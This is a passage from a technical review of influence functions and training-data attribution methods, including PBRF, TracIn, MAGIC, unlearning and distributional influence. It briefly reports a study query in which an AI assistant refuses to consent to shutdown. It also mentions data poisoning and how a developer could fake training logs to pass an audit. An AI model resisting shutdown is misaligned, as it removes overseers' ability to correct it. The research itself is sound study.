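Here G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, the average of JᵢᵀCᵢJᵢ over the examples. Jᵢ contains the derivatives of the outputs with respect to the parameters, and Cᵢ contains the second derivatives of cᵢ. Unlike the Hessian, G never has a negative eigenvalue, so G + λI is invertible for any positive λ.

In the one-parameter example, with λ close to zero, the PBRF lowers the prediction from 2 to 1.899, a fall of 0.101. The formula predicts a fall of 0.100. One would expect the prediction to fall after deleting a high target, but plain retraining raised it.

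### Tests against retraining and against the new target

For each model, Bae and colleagues trained a base network, deleted 20 randomly chosen training examples one at a time, and computed the parameters after each of the five changes. They measured each difference as the average distance between the networks' outputs on the training set. All five differences were negligible for logistic regression, but the warm-start, proximity and non-convergence gaps dominated for neural networks. The largest gaps were in a small language model (a two-layer transformer), where these three were 57.9, 30.8 and 61.7, compared with 5.0 for linearisation and 3.3 for the solver.

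Influence estimates of the change in test loss correlated with retraining results at 0.999 for logistic regression, but at only 0.032 for a multilayer perceptron (a plain layered network). The perceptron's correlation was 0.974 when the estimates were compared with the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) instead of retraining. The next table covers five networks trained on a tenth of MNIST. Each cell gives the Pearson correlation with the influence estimates, followed by the rank correlation.

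| Network | PBRF | Warm-start retraining | Cold-start retraining |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Multilayer perceptron | 0.98 / 0.99 | 0.22 / 0.35 | −0.55 / 0.01 |
| LeNet | 0.93 / 0.52 | 0.32 / 0.25 | −0.19 / 0.12 |
| AlexNet | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.51 / 0.58 | −0.16 / −0.08 |
| VGG13 | 0.98 / 0.77 | −0.28 / −0.51 | 0.45 / −0.07 |
| ResNet-20 | 0.81 / 0.76 | 0.02 / 0.09 | 0.09 / −0.06 |

With only 20 deletions, two unrelated quantities would have a Pearson correlation beyond ±0.44 about 5% of the time, so most of the retraining figures are indistinguishable from zero. The perceptron's −0.55 is probably due to one or two extreme deletions, since its rank correlation is 0.01. LeNet's 0.93 may also be partly due to extreme deletions, since its rank correlation is only 0.52. But the gap between the PBRF column and the other two is much too large to be sampling error.

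Bae and colleagues also varied the settings of a perceptron. Longer training shrank the non-convergence gap, and stronger weight decay shrank all five differences. More damping reduced the linearisation and solver errors but widened the proximity gap, so it gives a closer match to the PBRF but moves the PBRF further from retraining. Deleting a larger share of the data sharply increased the linearisation error. Depth had no strong effect, contrary to what Basu and colleagues had reported.

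A separate test on bigger networks had more mixed results. *Revisiting inverse Hessian vector products for calculating influence functions* (2024) compares LiSSA with the PBRF on ResNet-18 and ResNet-50, using 25 training images and 500 test images from ImageNet. The two agreed for some training images, and for others both were too close to zero to compare. For a third group, both were large but disagreed, perhaps because minimising the PBRF objective had moved the parameters too far for a quadratic approximation to be accurate. This disagreement is a problem because large influences are the ones people look for.

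### Use on large language models

The PBRF has become the standard account of what influence functions estimate in language models. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (2023) applies the formula to models with up to 52 billion parameters. To make this computationally feasible, it uses EK-FAC, which treats each layer separately and splits that layer's block of G into much smaller matrices. EK-FAC was about as accurate as LiSSA and much faster.

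One of the queries was an AI assistant's refusal to consent to being shut down. For the 52-billion-parameter model, the most influential training texts included a science-fiction scene in which a computer named Hal asks why the humans cannot stay, while one of them keeps his hand near a cutoff switch. For an 810-million-parameter model, the top texts shared words such as "continue" and "existing" with the refusal but were unrelated to its meaning. This contrast is in influence scores, which *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* tests against the PBRF, leaving open how well the PBRF captures what happens in training. According to the paper, the scores probably miss nonlinear events such as the formation of complex circuits. The study also covers only pretrained models and the parameters in their multilayer-perceptron layers, and searches only part of the pretraining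 data.

Later work has mostly adopted the target without retesting it. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, presents it as a classical way to avoid unrealistic assumptions. *Steering by Influence* (2026), which weights training texts to steer a language model's activations, describes the formula as the exact influence for the PBRF. This is true of the slope at ε = 0, but *Detecting Contaminated Code-Generation Prompt Batches via Influence Functions* (2026) points out that the formula is still an approximation for a finite change. *Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution* (2025) avoids the inverse by sampling parameters near the trained ones.

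### Further training with and without an example

Wei, Padhi and colleagues (2024), in *Final-Model-Only Data Attribution with a Unifying View of Gradient-Based Methods*, consider someone who has only the parameter file and the training data. This person cannot find out how much training example k contributed during the original run, but can train the model further to measure how sensitive it is to k now, which is what the paper proposes.

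- Train from θˢ on all the data and record the measurement m, such as the loss on a test example.
- Train from θˢ again without example k and record m.
- Subtract the first number from the second, which removes the effect of simply training for longer.
- Repeat with many random seeds, which change the order of the examples, and take the average.

In the one-parameter example, further training to convergence recovers the effect of the deletion alone, −0.091, whereas the PBRF gave −0.101. They differ because the PBRF holds the model at its current stage of training, where its prediction of 2 is 10 away from the deleted example's target, while further training improves the prediction until it is 9 away.

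Wei and colleagues derive an influence formula that takes this improvement into account. They approximate the loss around θˢ by a quadratic with a damping penalty, and do not assume that the gradient is zero. Further training on all the data then moves the parameters by

Δ = −(H + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(θˢ),

and leaving out example k changes the result by approximately

(1/n) (H + λI)⁻¹ [∇ℓₖ(θˢ) + ∇²ℓₖ(θˢ) Δ].

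As before, λ must outweigh any negative eigenvalue of H. If θˢ is a stationary point, Δ is zero and the formula reduces to the usual one. Otherwise the bracket is approximately the gradient of example k at θˢ + Δ, the point that further training would reach. In the example, Δ is 1 and the bracket is −20 + 2 = −18, which gives −0.090, close to the true −0.091. The usual formula leaves out the second term in the bracket and gives −0.100. Wei and colleagues also leave out this term in their experiments, to stay consistent with existing methods, so those experiments don't measure how much it would help on a real network.

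### The gradient product

The cheapest attribution score drops the curvature altogether. Consider a single step of gradient descent from θˢ with step size η. On all the data, the parameters move by −η∇L(θˢ). Without example k, they move by −η∇L(θˢ) + (η/n)∇ℓₖ(θˢ). The difference is (η/n)∇ℓₖ(θˢ), so the measurement changes by approximately

(η/n) ∇m(θˢ) · ∇ℓₖ(θˢ).

This is the gradient product, also called Grad-Dot. Wei and colleagues obtain it by keeping only the first-order terms of the loss and adding the damping penalty, which replaces η with 1/λ. When m is the loss on a test example, the score is large and positive if the gradients of the training and test examples point in the same direction.

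For more than one step, the curvature matters. Suppose θˢ is a minimum of a quadratic loss, and consider one eigenvector of its Hessian, with curvature a. After t steps without example k, the parameters have moved along that eigenvector by

(g/n) · [1 − (1 − ηa)ᵗ] / a,

where g is the component of ∇ℓₖ(θˢ) in that direction. For small t, this is about ηt·g/n, the gradient product. As t grows it approaches g/(na), the influence function. With η = 0.01, ten steps multiply g/n by 0.065 in a direction of curvature 10 and by 0.100 in a direction of curvature 0.01. After 10,000 steps the factors are 0.1 and 63. The gradient product gives both directions equal weight, so it should work well at first and then get worse. Damping has a similar effect to stopping early, with λ playing roughly the part of 1/(ηt), so choosing λ amounts to choosing how long the imaginary further training lasts.

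The experiments by Wei and colleagues largely agree with this. They used small networks on four tables of data, a ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, and the language model BERT, fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews. They left out examples one at a time, 100 for the tables and 50 for the images and text, and averaged the results over 100 seeds. They then compared these results with eight attribution methods using cosine similarity, which measures how close two lists of scores are to proportional. The gradient product was among the closest at the start, but its similarity declined as further training continued. Influence functions computed with LiSSA or conjugate gradients held steady or improved, but never reached the gradient product's highest similarity.

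On CIFAR-10 and the film reviews, similarities were much lower for every method. All but one or two of the reviews had a sensitivity near zero, and Wei and colleagues concede that here the methods may not resemble further training at all. Averaging over more seeds raised the similarity in every case, and most of the increase came within the first 10 or 20. The whole study took about 3,000 GPU-hours, which explains why nobody has done this on a large language model.

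*Under the Influence* ranks the methods differently. It tests whether attribution methods pick out training data relevant to a language model's grammatical and factual knowledge. The gradient product was consistently the weakest of the three methods tested, and K-FAC, a close relative of EK-FAC, was the most consistent. The two findings are compatible because relevance to a piece of knowledge and sensitivity over a few more training steps are different targets. An attribution method can therefore be called the most accurate only for a stated target and amount of further training. Wei and colleagues leave open how much further training is right. With too little, the effect may be too small to measure, and with too much, the result is no longer about the model in hand.

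### Whether the target was chosen to fit the method

Wei and colleagues object that the PBRF uses a non-standard objective, tailored to be close to influence functions. The history supports them, since *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* notes that other researchers had proposed the Gauss-Newton formula as an approximation to the classical one before Bae and colleagues supplied a response function to match it. The PBRF also includes the warm start, the damping and the lack of convergence by definition, so a high correlation with it can only show that the linearisation and the solver work.

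The graph study's results can mislead in this way because it scores each method against a different target. The study extends the PBRF to networks that learn from graphs, where the change to the data is an added or deleted link. It reports correlations of up to 0.95 between the new method's predictions and its PBRF, compared with 0.09 and 0.14 between an older method's predictions and the results of retraining from the original initial parameters. These correlations are not evidence that the new method predicts retraining any better.

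Some tests use targets that were not designed around the formula. In an appendix, Bae and colleagues trained perceptrons further with the ordinary loss, once on all the data and once without the example, and took the difference. Wei and colleagues later refined this measure by averaging over seeds. On four datasets, its correlation with influence estimates ranged from 0.52 to 0.92, compared with 0.05 to 0.44 for warm-start retraining without the adjustment and 0.85 to 0.98 for the PBRF. Tailoring the target to the formula therefore inflates the agreement, but on small networks a good part of the agreement remains without it. For image and text models, the low similarities that Wei and colleagues found are a reason to doubt that it does.

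Bae and colleagues reply that most uses of influence functions do not need exact retraining. Their main case is finding mislabelled examples. They gave random labels to a tenth of the examples in a small MNIST training set, then ranked every example by its influence on the total training loss. Checking the top fifth of the PBRF's ranking uncovered more than 80% of the mislabelled examples, and influence functions did similarly well. Wei and colleagues flipped a fifth of the labels among the examples they left out, and measured how often further training ranked a flipped example above a correct one. It did so 76% and 63% of the time on two tabular datasets and 99.5% of the time on the film reviews, compared with 50% for guessing. A rough ranking is enough for this use because a human checks the labels in the end. But the test is easy, and the MNIST experiment compared the rankings only with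 inspecting examples at random. Ranking examples by their training loss might have done as well.

Improving a dataset demands more of the estimates, because somebody will train on the result. *Influence Functions for Edge Edits in Non-Convex Graph Neural Networks* reports that training on graphs edited to lower the validation loss raised test accuracy on the Cora citation network from 81.0% to 82.1%, while edits chosen by the older method gave 80.9%. On two other citation networks the gains were 0.3 and 0.8 percentage points, within the spread between runs. The estimates therefore helped actual training only a little.

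Other uses depend on what training would have produced without the data. If a patient withdraws consent for the use of their records, the natural standard is a model trained without them. A local measure can fail here, as in the two-parameter network, where the sensitivity to the second example is zero although the whole value of b came from that example. The same problem arises in paying people for the data they contributed, or in deciding whether a document caused a model's behavior. Bae and colleagues also list data poisoning, in which an attacker plants harmful training examples, among the uses the PBRF can serve. That seems right when the victim fine-tunes a model the attacker already has. If the victim trains from scratch, the attacker needs to predict the outcome of that run. When Wei and colleagues compared the gradient-based scores with retraining from scratch on two of their tables,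 the similarity was close to zero.

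## The trained model defined as the output of a training procedure

Developers usually have more than the parameter file. They also have the training data, the code and the settings, so they can run the training again. For them, the trained model can be whatever the run returns:

θ_T = A(D, θ₀, seed).

D is the training data, θ₀ the initial parameters and T the number of steps. A stands for the rest of the procedure, such as the architecture, the step sizes and the rule for stopping. If we fix everything but the data, each dataset leads to exactly one set of final parameters, however many minima the loss has. The effect of deleting training example k on a measurement m is then the difference between two runs:

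m(A(D without k, θ₀, seed)) − m(A(D, θ₀, seed)).

Both runs return parameters whether or not they reach a minimum, so the definition does not require the parameters to be optimal. In the example with two wells, the run that stopped after two steps ended at −0.856. Without the tilt it would have ended at −0.800, so the effect of the tilt is 0.056. For the run from 0.05, which ends in the other well without the tilt, the effect is 2.036, whereas the influence function gives 0.034.

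Deleting example k should leave the rest of the schedule unchanged, so the usual convention is to keep the same batches and give k a weight of zero whenever it appears. If every later example instead moved forward one place, all the later batches would change, and the result would mix the effect of deleting k with the effect of reshuffling.

A rerun for every candidate example would cost too much, so a cheaper estimate is useful.

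### Unrolled differentiation

A training run is a long chain of simple updates, and the chain rule applies to it as to any other composite function. Increase the weight of example k by ε, as before. Each step of gradient descent becomes

θₜ₊₁(ε) = θₜ(ε) − η[∇L(θₜ(ε)) + ε∇ℓₖ(θₜ(ε))].

Write uₜ for the derivative of θₜ with respect to ε at ε = 0. Differentiating both sides gives

uₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)uₜ − η∇ℓₖ(θₜ),

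where Hₜ is the Hessian at θₜ. The initial parameters don't depend on ε, so u₀ = 0. The last term is the direct push from example k at this step. The first term carries forward the pushes from earlier steps, which shrink in directions of moderate positive curvature and grow in directions of negative curvature. With random batches, Hₜ belongs to the current batch, and the direct push appears only when the batch includes k.

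For a deletion, the predicted change in the parameters is δₜ = −uₜ/n, which follows

δₜ₊₁ = (I − ηHₜ)δₜ + (η/n)∇ℓₖ(θₜ).

This is unrolled differentiation. An example is the two-step run from −0.5 with a step size of 0.1, where the tilt 0.3θ is example k's contribution to the loss, so (1/n)∇ℓₖ is 0.3 everywhere.

- The first step takes θ from −0.5 to −0.68, and δ₁ = 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.03.
- The curvature at −0.68 is about 1.549, so the second step multiplies the existing change by 1 − 0.1549 = 0.845 and adds another 0.03. This gives δ₂ ≈ 0.0554.

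The rerun without the tilt differs by 0.0561. The small gap is again the error of the straight-line approximation.

### TracIn and the missing term

TracIn, a popular attribution method, also follows the training run. It multiplies the training example's gradient by the test example's gradient at several saved checkpoints and sums the products. In practice people often use only the last checkpoint, which reduces TracIn to the gradient product.

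The parameter change behind this sum is (η/n)Σ∇ℓₖ(θₜ), the total of the direct pushes. Schioppa and colleagues prove in their Theorem 2 that the exact derivative has another part. In the notation above,

u_T = −Σ η∇ℓₖ(θₜ) − Σ ηHₜuₜ,

and TracIn omits the second sum. In the two-step run, TracIn gives 0.03 + 0.03 = 0.06 instead of 0.0554.

The omission matters more over longer runs. After 100 steps, the parameter has settled at −1.036 and the exact derivative at 0.034, the value the influence function gives. TracIn's total is 3.0, although deleting the tilt moves the parameter by only 0.036. A real example's gradient usually shrinks as the network fits it, so TracIn's total need not keep growing this way, but the method still counts every push as permanent.

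TracIn also does not account for the order of the steps, since a sum is the same in any order. If example k appears only in the first batch of the two-step run, its push of 0.03 shrinks to 0.025 during the second step. If k appears only in the second batch, the full 0.03 remains. TracIn gives 0.03 in both cases.

### Exact derivatives in MAGIC

The recursion above needs one vector as large as the model for every training example. Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, avoid this by working backwards from a single measurement. Start with g_T = ∇m(θ_T), the sensitivity of the measurement to the final parameters, and step back through the run:

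gₜ = (I − ηHₜ)gₜ₊₁.

Each gₜ is the sensitivity of the final measurement to the parameters at step t. The predicted effect of deleting example k is then (η/n)Σ gₜ₊₁ · ∇ℓₖ(θₜ). In the two-step run, with θ itself as the measurement, g₂ = 1 and g₁ = 0.845, so the total is 0.03 × 1 + 0.03 × 0.845 = 0.0554, the same as before. This method needs only one backward pass to cover every training example. It also works for Adam if the state at each step includes the running averages of the gradients.

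The backward pass needs the parameters from every step, in reverse order. Storing a full copy for each step would take too much space, so MAGIC keeps a number of copies proportional to log T and recomputes the rest.

Ilyas and Engstrom call their problem single-model attribution. If each rerun used a new seed, part of the change in the test loss would come from the seed, and no attribution method could predict that part from the data. By fixing the initial parameters and the data order, they make the answer depend only on the data. They tested MAGIC on three tasks:

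- training ResNet-9, a small image classifier, on CIFAR-10
- fine-tuning GPT-2, a language model with 125 million parameters, on 4,608 passages of Wikipedia text
- fine-tuning a low-rank correction to the language model Gemma-2B on about 300,000 examples of instructions and answers.

For each task, they deleted a random share of the training data, retrained with the same seed, and recorded the loss on individual test examples. They repeated this many times and computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual losses. When they deleted 1% of the data, the average correlation was 0.96 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods, and 0.97 on Gemma-2B, where earlier methods did no better than guessing. The predictions also had the right magnitude, whereas those of earlier methods were off by orders of magnitude.

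The earlier methods were EK-FAC and TRAK. TRAK computes influence in a linear approximation of the network around its final parameters. The comparison is a little unfair to EK-FAC, which usually estimates the PBRF rather than the result of a rerun. But the new method is much better for predicting what a rerun would produce, at least in these settings.

MAGIC's accuracy fell as the deleted share grew to 20%, as one would expect of a straight-line approximation.

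MAGIC needs a separate backward pass for each test example, and each pass takes about three to five times as much compute as training the model. Fifty test images would therefore take as much compute as 150 to 250 training runs. Ilyas and Engstrom found TRAK and EK-FAC 20 to 100 times slower than MAGIC for a single CIFAR-10 test image, but the compute those two methods need barely rises with more test images.

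MAGIC also requires training to be smooth, meaning that a small change in the data weights changes the derivative only slightly. Ilyas and Engstrom acknowledge that many standard training routines are not smooth. They added a small constant inside a square root in Adam to stop the derivatives from blowing up. Another workaround is to train for a few hundred steps first and treat the result as θ₀, but the derivative then does not include the data's effect during those steps. The same limit applies to fine-tuning, where θ₀ contains everything the model learned in pretraining.

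### How small changes grow along a run

The run from 0.05 shows why smoothness matters. Reducing the weight of the tilt moves the hump to the left, past the starting point when the weight falls to about 0.665. Below that weight, a long run ends in the right well instead of the left. The derivative at full weight is correct, but it can't be used to predict this jump.

Near the hump, the curvature is about −3.93, so each step of size 0.1 multiplies any small difference between two runs by 1.39. If one run starts exactly on the hump and another starts 0.00001 away, they are more than 0.1 apart after 28 steps.

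Schioppa and colleagues' Theorem 3 bounds this growth for networks in general. Let S be the sum of the step sizes over the run. Then

‖θ_T(ε) − θ_T(0)‖ ≤ CεS(1 + exp(2KS)).

C limits how much the reweighting changes the gradient, and K limits how quickly the losses and their gradients change as the parameters move. The bound is pessimistic because it assumes that all curvature amplifies differences, although moderate positive curvature reduces them. It shows that exponential growth is possible, but determining whether it happens requires an experiment.

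The experiments used BERT fine-tuned to classify the sentiment of film reviews, and a ResNet trained from scratch on CIFAR-10. For each model, two runs continued from the same checkpoint partway through training, one with the ordinary loss and one with extra weight on 16 training examples. The batches and all other random choices were the same. The distance between the two sets of parameters grew exponentially with the sum of the step sizes, S, quickly at first and then more slowly. For BERT, the fitted growth rate in the slower phase was between 30 and 130 per unit of S. At BERT's training step size of 10⁻⁵, the distance would double every 530 to 2,300 steps.

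They then tested whether influence scores keep their predictive power as training continues. They chose 32 training examples and 16 test examples, reduced the weight of one training example at a time by a hundredth, and continued training from a checkpoint. At each step they compared the 512 resulting changes in test loss with scores computed once, at the starting checkpoint. They repeated the experiment nine times with different examples.

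For BERT, the correlation was high after a few steps, then fell quickly and hovered around zero. For the ResNet, TracIn's correlation peaked at about 0.3 and faded more slowly. Using three checkpoints for TracIn instead of one did not help. BERT's correlation also faded more slowly when fine-tuning used SGD instead of Adam.

Schioppa and colleagues conclude that influence methods can predict only a limited number of further training steps, so they suggest using them to correct wrong predictions through brief fine-tuning. They find the 50 training examples that most support a wrong prediction, relabel them with the right answer, and fine-tune for at most 50 steps. On BERT this worked much better than relabelling random examples from the predicted class, but on the ResNet it raised the success rate by only about 2% on average.

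### Why MAGIC's predictions do not fade

MAGIC predicts the outcome of whole runs, which seems to contradict these results. Much of the difference probably comes from how the scores are computed. Schioppa and colleagues computed theirs at one checkpoint and kept them fixed, whereas MAGIC tracks each example's effect through all the training steps. The true effect changes at every step as the curvature shrinks some parameter changes and amplifies others, so fixed scores would become outdated even if every effect were exactly proportional to the change in the example's weight.

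An exact derivative is still correct under exponential growth. If a run multiplies every small change by 1,000, the derivative is also 1,000 times larger. But growth can narrow the range of changes for which a straight line is accurate. In the run from 0.05, the derivative is useful only until the tilt loses about a third of its weight.

Ilyas and Engstrom's experimental choices probably kept this range wide. They used smooth training routines, and their ResNet-9 run lasted only 12 epochs with batches of 1,000, or 600 steps. Schioppa and colleagues trained their ResNet for 200 epochs with batches of 128, or about 78,000 steps. Ilyas and Engstrom also deleted examples at random, so the effects of deleting helpful and harmful examples partly cancelled out. Deleting the 500 most helpful images for one prediction would be a harder test than deleting 500 random ones.

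MAGIC's results show that reruns of short, smooth training can be predictable. They don't justify the same conclusion about the pretraining of a large language model, particularly since Cai and colleagues found directions of negative curvature in every pretraining run they examined.

### Whether parameters show what they were trained on

Unrolled differentiation needs the training data and their order as well as the parameters. This information cannot always be recovered from the parameters, because different datasets can lead to the same parameters.

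Machine unlearning tries to remove the effect of some data, such as a patient's withdrawn records, from a trained model. A common definition counts example k as unlearned if training without k could have produced the model's parameters. *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning* (Thudi, Jia and colleagues, 2021) compares training to building a Lego castle with blocks borrowed from friends. Suppose two friends lent identical blocks, and one wants theirs back. The builder could give that friend an unused block from the other and leave the castle as it is. A builder who paints well could even make other blocks look identical.

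When the one-parameter model that predicts the same number for every input is trained with squared error, the gradient depends only on the average target. Full-batch training on the targets 2 and 4 therefore takes exactly the same steps as training on 1 and 5, and both runs approach a prediction of 3. Without the larger target, the first run would have approached 2 and the second 1, so the larger target has a different effect in each run even though the parameters are identical. By the common definition of unlearning, the model trained on 2 and 4 has already unlearned both targets, because training on 1 and 5 gives the same result.

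Thudi and colleagues show that a training step on a real network can be almost reproduced without a particular image it used. SGD uses only the average gradient of each batch, and the averages of large batches tend to be close to each other. They trained LeNet5, a small image classifier, on MNIST, took steps that had used a particular image, and searched for batches without it that gave almost the same result. With batches of 1,000, the resulting parameters differed from the recorded ones by only about 10⁻⁶. A dishonest developer could use such batches to fake a training log in which the image never appears. The fake log could pass an audit, because an auditor would have to tolerate small errors caused by rounding differences between computers.

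These near-matches are weaker than the exact case provided by the targets, which is enough by itself to establish the logical point. Each replacement step starts from the recorded parameters, so errors don't accumulate. In a real run on the replacement batches, errors would carry over from step to step and could grow exponentially, so the run might end at different parameters. The developer also chooses the replacement batches after training, which would be much harder if a rule fixed the order of the data in advance. Thudi and colleagues leave such restrictions to future work.

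Parameters can still be good evidence about training data. If a language model reproduces a long private letter word for word, it was almost certainly trained on that letter. But parameters cannot prove that an example was absent. Thudi and colleagues conclude that unlearning is well defined only as a property of the algorithm, so a developer who claims to have unlearned something must let outsiders check which algorithm ran. *Machine Unlearning via Information Theoretic Regularization* (2025) proposes a statistical test on the model's outputs instead.

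### When the model affects its own training data

In the notation A(D, θ₀, seed), the data D is a fixed list, so one can delete an example without changing the others. In reinforcement learning, however, a model learns from the rewards its actions receive, so what it learns now affects the data it collects later. Some training of language models after pretraining works this way.

Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, distinguishes two questions about removing an example from such a run. The replay question is how the final model would differ if all the later data stayed as recorded. The intervention question is how it would differ if the altered model collected new data. In both cases, removal means the model still sees the example but does not learn from it.

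The answers can have opposite signs, as Rege proves with a learner that chooses twice between two slot machines. In a simplified version, the learner starts with a 0.25 probability of choosing machine 1. It chooses machine 1, wins, and raises the probability to 0.5. It then plays again with a larger step size of 1.5, and both machines always pay out. Each win shifts the learner towards the machine that paid, with a larger update if the learner was unlikely to choose that machine. The table shows the final probability of choosing machine 1.

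| | Second play on machine 1 | Second play on machine 0 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| With the first update | 0.953 | 0.047 |
| Without the first update | 0.993 | 0.043 |

With the first update, the second play is equally likely to be on either machine, so the average final probability of choosing machine 1 is 0.500. Without the update, the learner would choose machine 1 for its second play only a quarter of the time. Intervention uses these changed odds and gives an average of 0.281, so the first win made the learner much more likely to choose machine 1. Replay keeps the original odds and gives 0.518 without the update, which makes it seem that the first win made the learner slightly less likely to choose machine 1.

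Rege shows that, in general, the intervention effect is the average replay effect plus a term for the change in which data the model collects. Replay cannot determine this term, even if we knew exactly how the model would respond to every possible sequence of later data, because the records don't show how the environment would react to a different model. MAGIC would have the same limit if applied to a recorded run of this kind, because it differentiates through the data the run actually used.

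If the model affects its future data only through its choice of actions, and the probabilities of those actions are known, we can estimate the extra term by reweighting the recorded data. Training on a fixed list of prompts with a fixed scoring rule would meet this condition, but training on conversations with users who react to the model generally would not. The problem is also less serious with small steps, because the gap between replay and intervention shrinks with the square of the learning rate as long as the model keeps a reasonable chance of choosing either machine. The slot-machine example needed a very large step to reverse the sign.

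Rege's results are purely theoretical, so they don't show how large the gap is for language models. They do change what the answer describes, because the intervention effect is an average over the many sequences of data the altered model could collect, not the outcome of one run.

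## The trained model defined as one draw from many possible runs

Rerunning a training script with a new seed produces different parameters. Fixing the seed avoids this, but the choice of seed is arbitrary. If deleting an example matters with seed 1 but not with seed 2, we have learned little about the example. So we can let the seed vary and ask what training on this dataset tends to produce.

Training on a dataset D with a random seed produces final parameters that follow a probability distribution, μ_D. A trained model is one draw from μ_D. Each run gives one value of any measurement m of the model, so m also has a distribution across runs.

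For the loss with two wells, suppose the starting point is equally likely to be anywhere between −1 and 1, the step size is 0.1 and the runs are long. The hump is at 0.075, so μ_D puts a probability of 53.75% on −1.036 and 46.25% on 0.960. Without the tilt, the hump is at 0, and the runs split evenly between −1 and 1.

We still have to choose what the seed varies. In pretraining it usually sets both the initial parameters and the order of the data. In fine-tuning the initial parameters are mostly fixed, so μ_D is the distribution over data orders for one pretrained model. *The FID Lottery* (2026) measures the sources of variation separately for an image-generating model, whose training also adds random noise at every step. Varying only the noise reproduced 77% of the usual spread between runs, varying only the initial parameters 67%, and varying only the data order 51%. The effects of these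 sources overlap, so fixing one reduces the spread by less than its percentage.

### Influence on the mean, the variance and the whole distribution

Deleting training example k changes μ_D into another distribution. Mlodozeniec and colleagues call the resulting difference in the measurement's distribution the distributional influence of k. Let X be the measurement after training on all the data and Y the measurement after training without k. They compare X and Y in three ways:

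- the change in the mean, E[Y] − E[X]
- the change in the variance, Var(Y) − Var(X)
- the Wasserstein distance, which compares the whole distributions.

When each run produces a single number, one can compute the Wasserstein distance by training equally often with and without k, sorting both lists of results, pairing them in order, and taking the root mean square of the differences. If X is always 0 and Y is −1 in half the runs and 1 in the other half, both means are 0, but the Wasserstein distance is 1.

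In the two-well example, with θ itself as the measurement, deleting the tilt raises the mean by 0.113 and the variance by 0.010. The Wasserstein distance between the distributions with and without the tilt is about 0.40. It is larger than the change in the mean because 3.75% of the starts now lead to the other well, and the distance squares each move, which gives those large moves more weight.

To predict these changes without retraining, Mlodozeniec and colleagues train on all the data with many seeds, then use unrolled differentiation to shift each run's result by the predicted effect of the deletion. In a regression with one input variable, the most influential training point depended on whether they measured influence by the change in the average prediction or by Wasserstein distance. Removing point 30 moved the average prediction at a test input the most. Removing point 31 moved the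 average only modestly but made the predictions vary much more from run to run, which a comparison of averages would miss. Point 31 was the most influential by Wasserstein distance.

They also tried this on a small network trained on MNIST, using influence functions to choose examples whose removal should reduce the variance of a measurement while hardly changing its mean. Retraining without those examples had the predicted effect.

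It is harder to say how often the measures disagree. For two small networks, Mlodozeniec and colleagues chose 20 random subsets, each a tenth of the data, removed each one separately, and ranked the 20 deletions by each measure. The top two deletions by mean and by Wasserstein distance overlapped by 47% on one task and 54% on the other. The top two by mean and by variance overlapped by only 8% and 11%, about what two random rankings would give. Some of this disagreement may be noise, because they used 50 seeds per dataset, and a variance estimated from 50 normally distributed results is typically off by about 20%. In the same experiments, only one attribution method, unrolled differentiation, predicted the changes in variance, so the MNIST success probably depended on choosing extreme examples.

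### Influence functions as a limit of long training

Mlodozeniec and colleagues also prove two theorems that derive influence functions without assuming a unique minimum. Their Theorem 2 is about δₜ, the change in the parameters at step t that unrolled differentiation predicts for deleting example k. It covers SGD with step sizes that satisfy

Σ ηₜ = ∞ and Σ ηₜ² < ∞.

The steps must shrink slowly enough that training can still travel any distance, but fast enough that the noise from random batches dies out. Step sizes of 1/t satisfy both conditions. If such a run approaches local minima and not a saddle, then as t grows,

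n δₜ → H⁺∇ℓₖ(θ*) + v, where Hv = 0.

H⁺ is the pseudoinverse of the Hessian, which inverts the nonzero eigenvalues and leaves the zero eigenvalues at zero. The first term is therefore the influence function, restricted to directions with curvature. The vector v is a movement along flat directions. It depends on the history of the run and may never converge.

The theorem needs several other assumptions:

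- The gradients and Hessians are bounded and change smoothly, and θₜ and δₜ stay bounded.
- At the minima, the gradient of example k has no component along a flat direction. If it had one, the example would keep pushing in a direction where nothing pushes back, and δₜ would grow without limit.
- The nonzero eigenvalues at the minima all exceed some positive number.
- Gradient descent in continuous time, started near the minima, converges to them quickly enough.

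These assumptions are much weaker than convexity, and they allow a valley of minima. But the theorem describes the limit of an infinitely long run that converges. Neither the ImageNet runs of Zhang and colleagues nor the language-model runs of Cai and colleagues ended near a local minimum.

In a test on a small network that predicts the strength of concrete, the changes predicted by influence functions and by unrolled differentiation reached a correlation of about 90% late in training. They agreed more closely with smaller step sizes. The measurement barely depended on the flat directions, so ignoring v had little effect. The test compared the two estimates with each other, not with the results of retraining.

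Mlodozeniec and colleagues conclude that, late in training, adding (1/n)H⁺∇ℓₖ to the parameters of each model trained on all the data gives approximate samples of models trained without k. This works badly in the two-well example. Shifting each minimum by the amount the influence function predicts raises the mean of θ by 0.038, but the true increase is 0.113. The missing 0.075 comes from the 3.75% of starts that lead to the left well with the tilt and to the right well without it, a change of well that a small offset to the final parameters can't reproduce.

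The influence function still misses about two thirds of the effect when the change to the data is smaller. If we remove only a hundredth of the tilt, the hump moves about a hundredth as far, so both parts of the effect shrink by about the same factor. Unrolled differentiation includes the missing part in principle, because a finite run that starts very close to the hump has an enormous derivative. But such starts are so rare that a sample of 50 runs would probably contain none.

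Theorem 3 replaces the training run with a Boltzmann distribution, which gives parameters a probability that falls exponentially with their loss:

p(θ) ∝ exp(−βL(θ)).

The number β is the inverse temperature. The motivation is that SGD with a suitable amount of added Gaussian noise ends up in a distribution of this form. As β grows (as the temperature falls), the probability concentrates on the global minima. Reducing the weight of example k by ε turns the loss into L − εℓₖ and the distribution P₀ into P_ε. Now suppose we try to imitate this change by moving every θ to θ + εr(θ), for some smooth function r, and call the result T_εP₀. The theorem measures the remaining error by

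F(r, ε) = lim (1/β) KL(T_εP₀ ‖ P_ε) as β → ∞,

where KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another. For small enough ε, no r gives a smaller F than one that equals H⁺∇ℓₖ on the global minima. In words, the influence function is the best small shift for turning the old low-temperature distribution into the new one.

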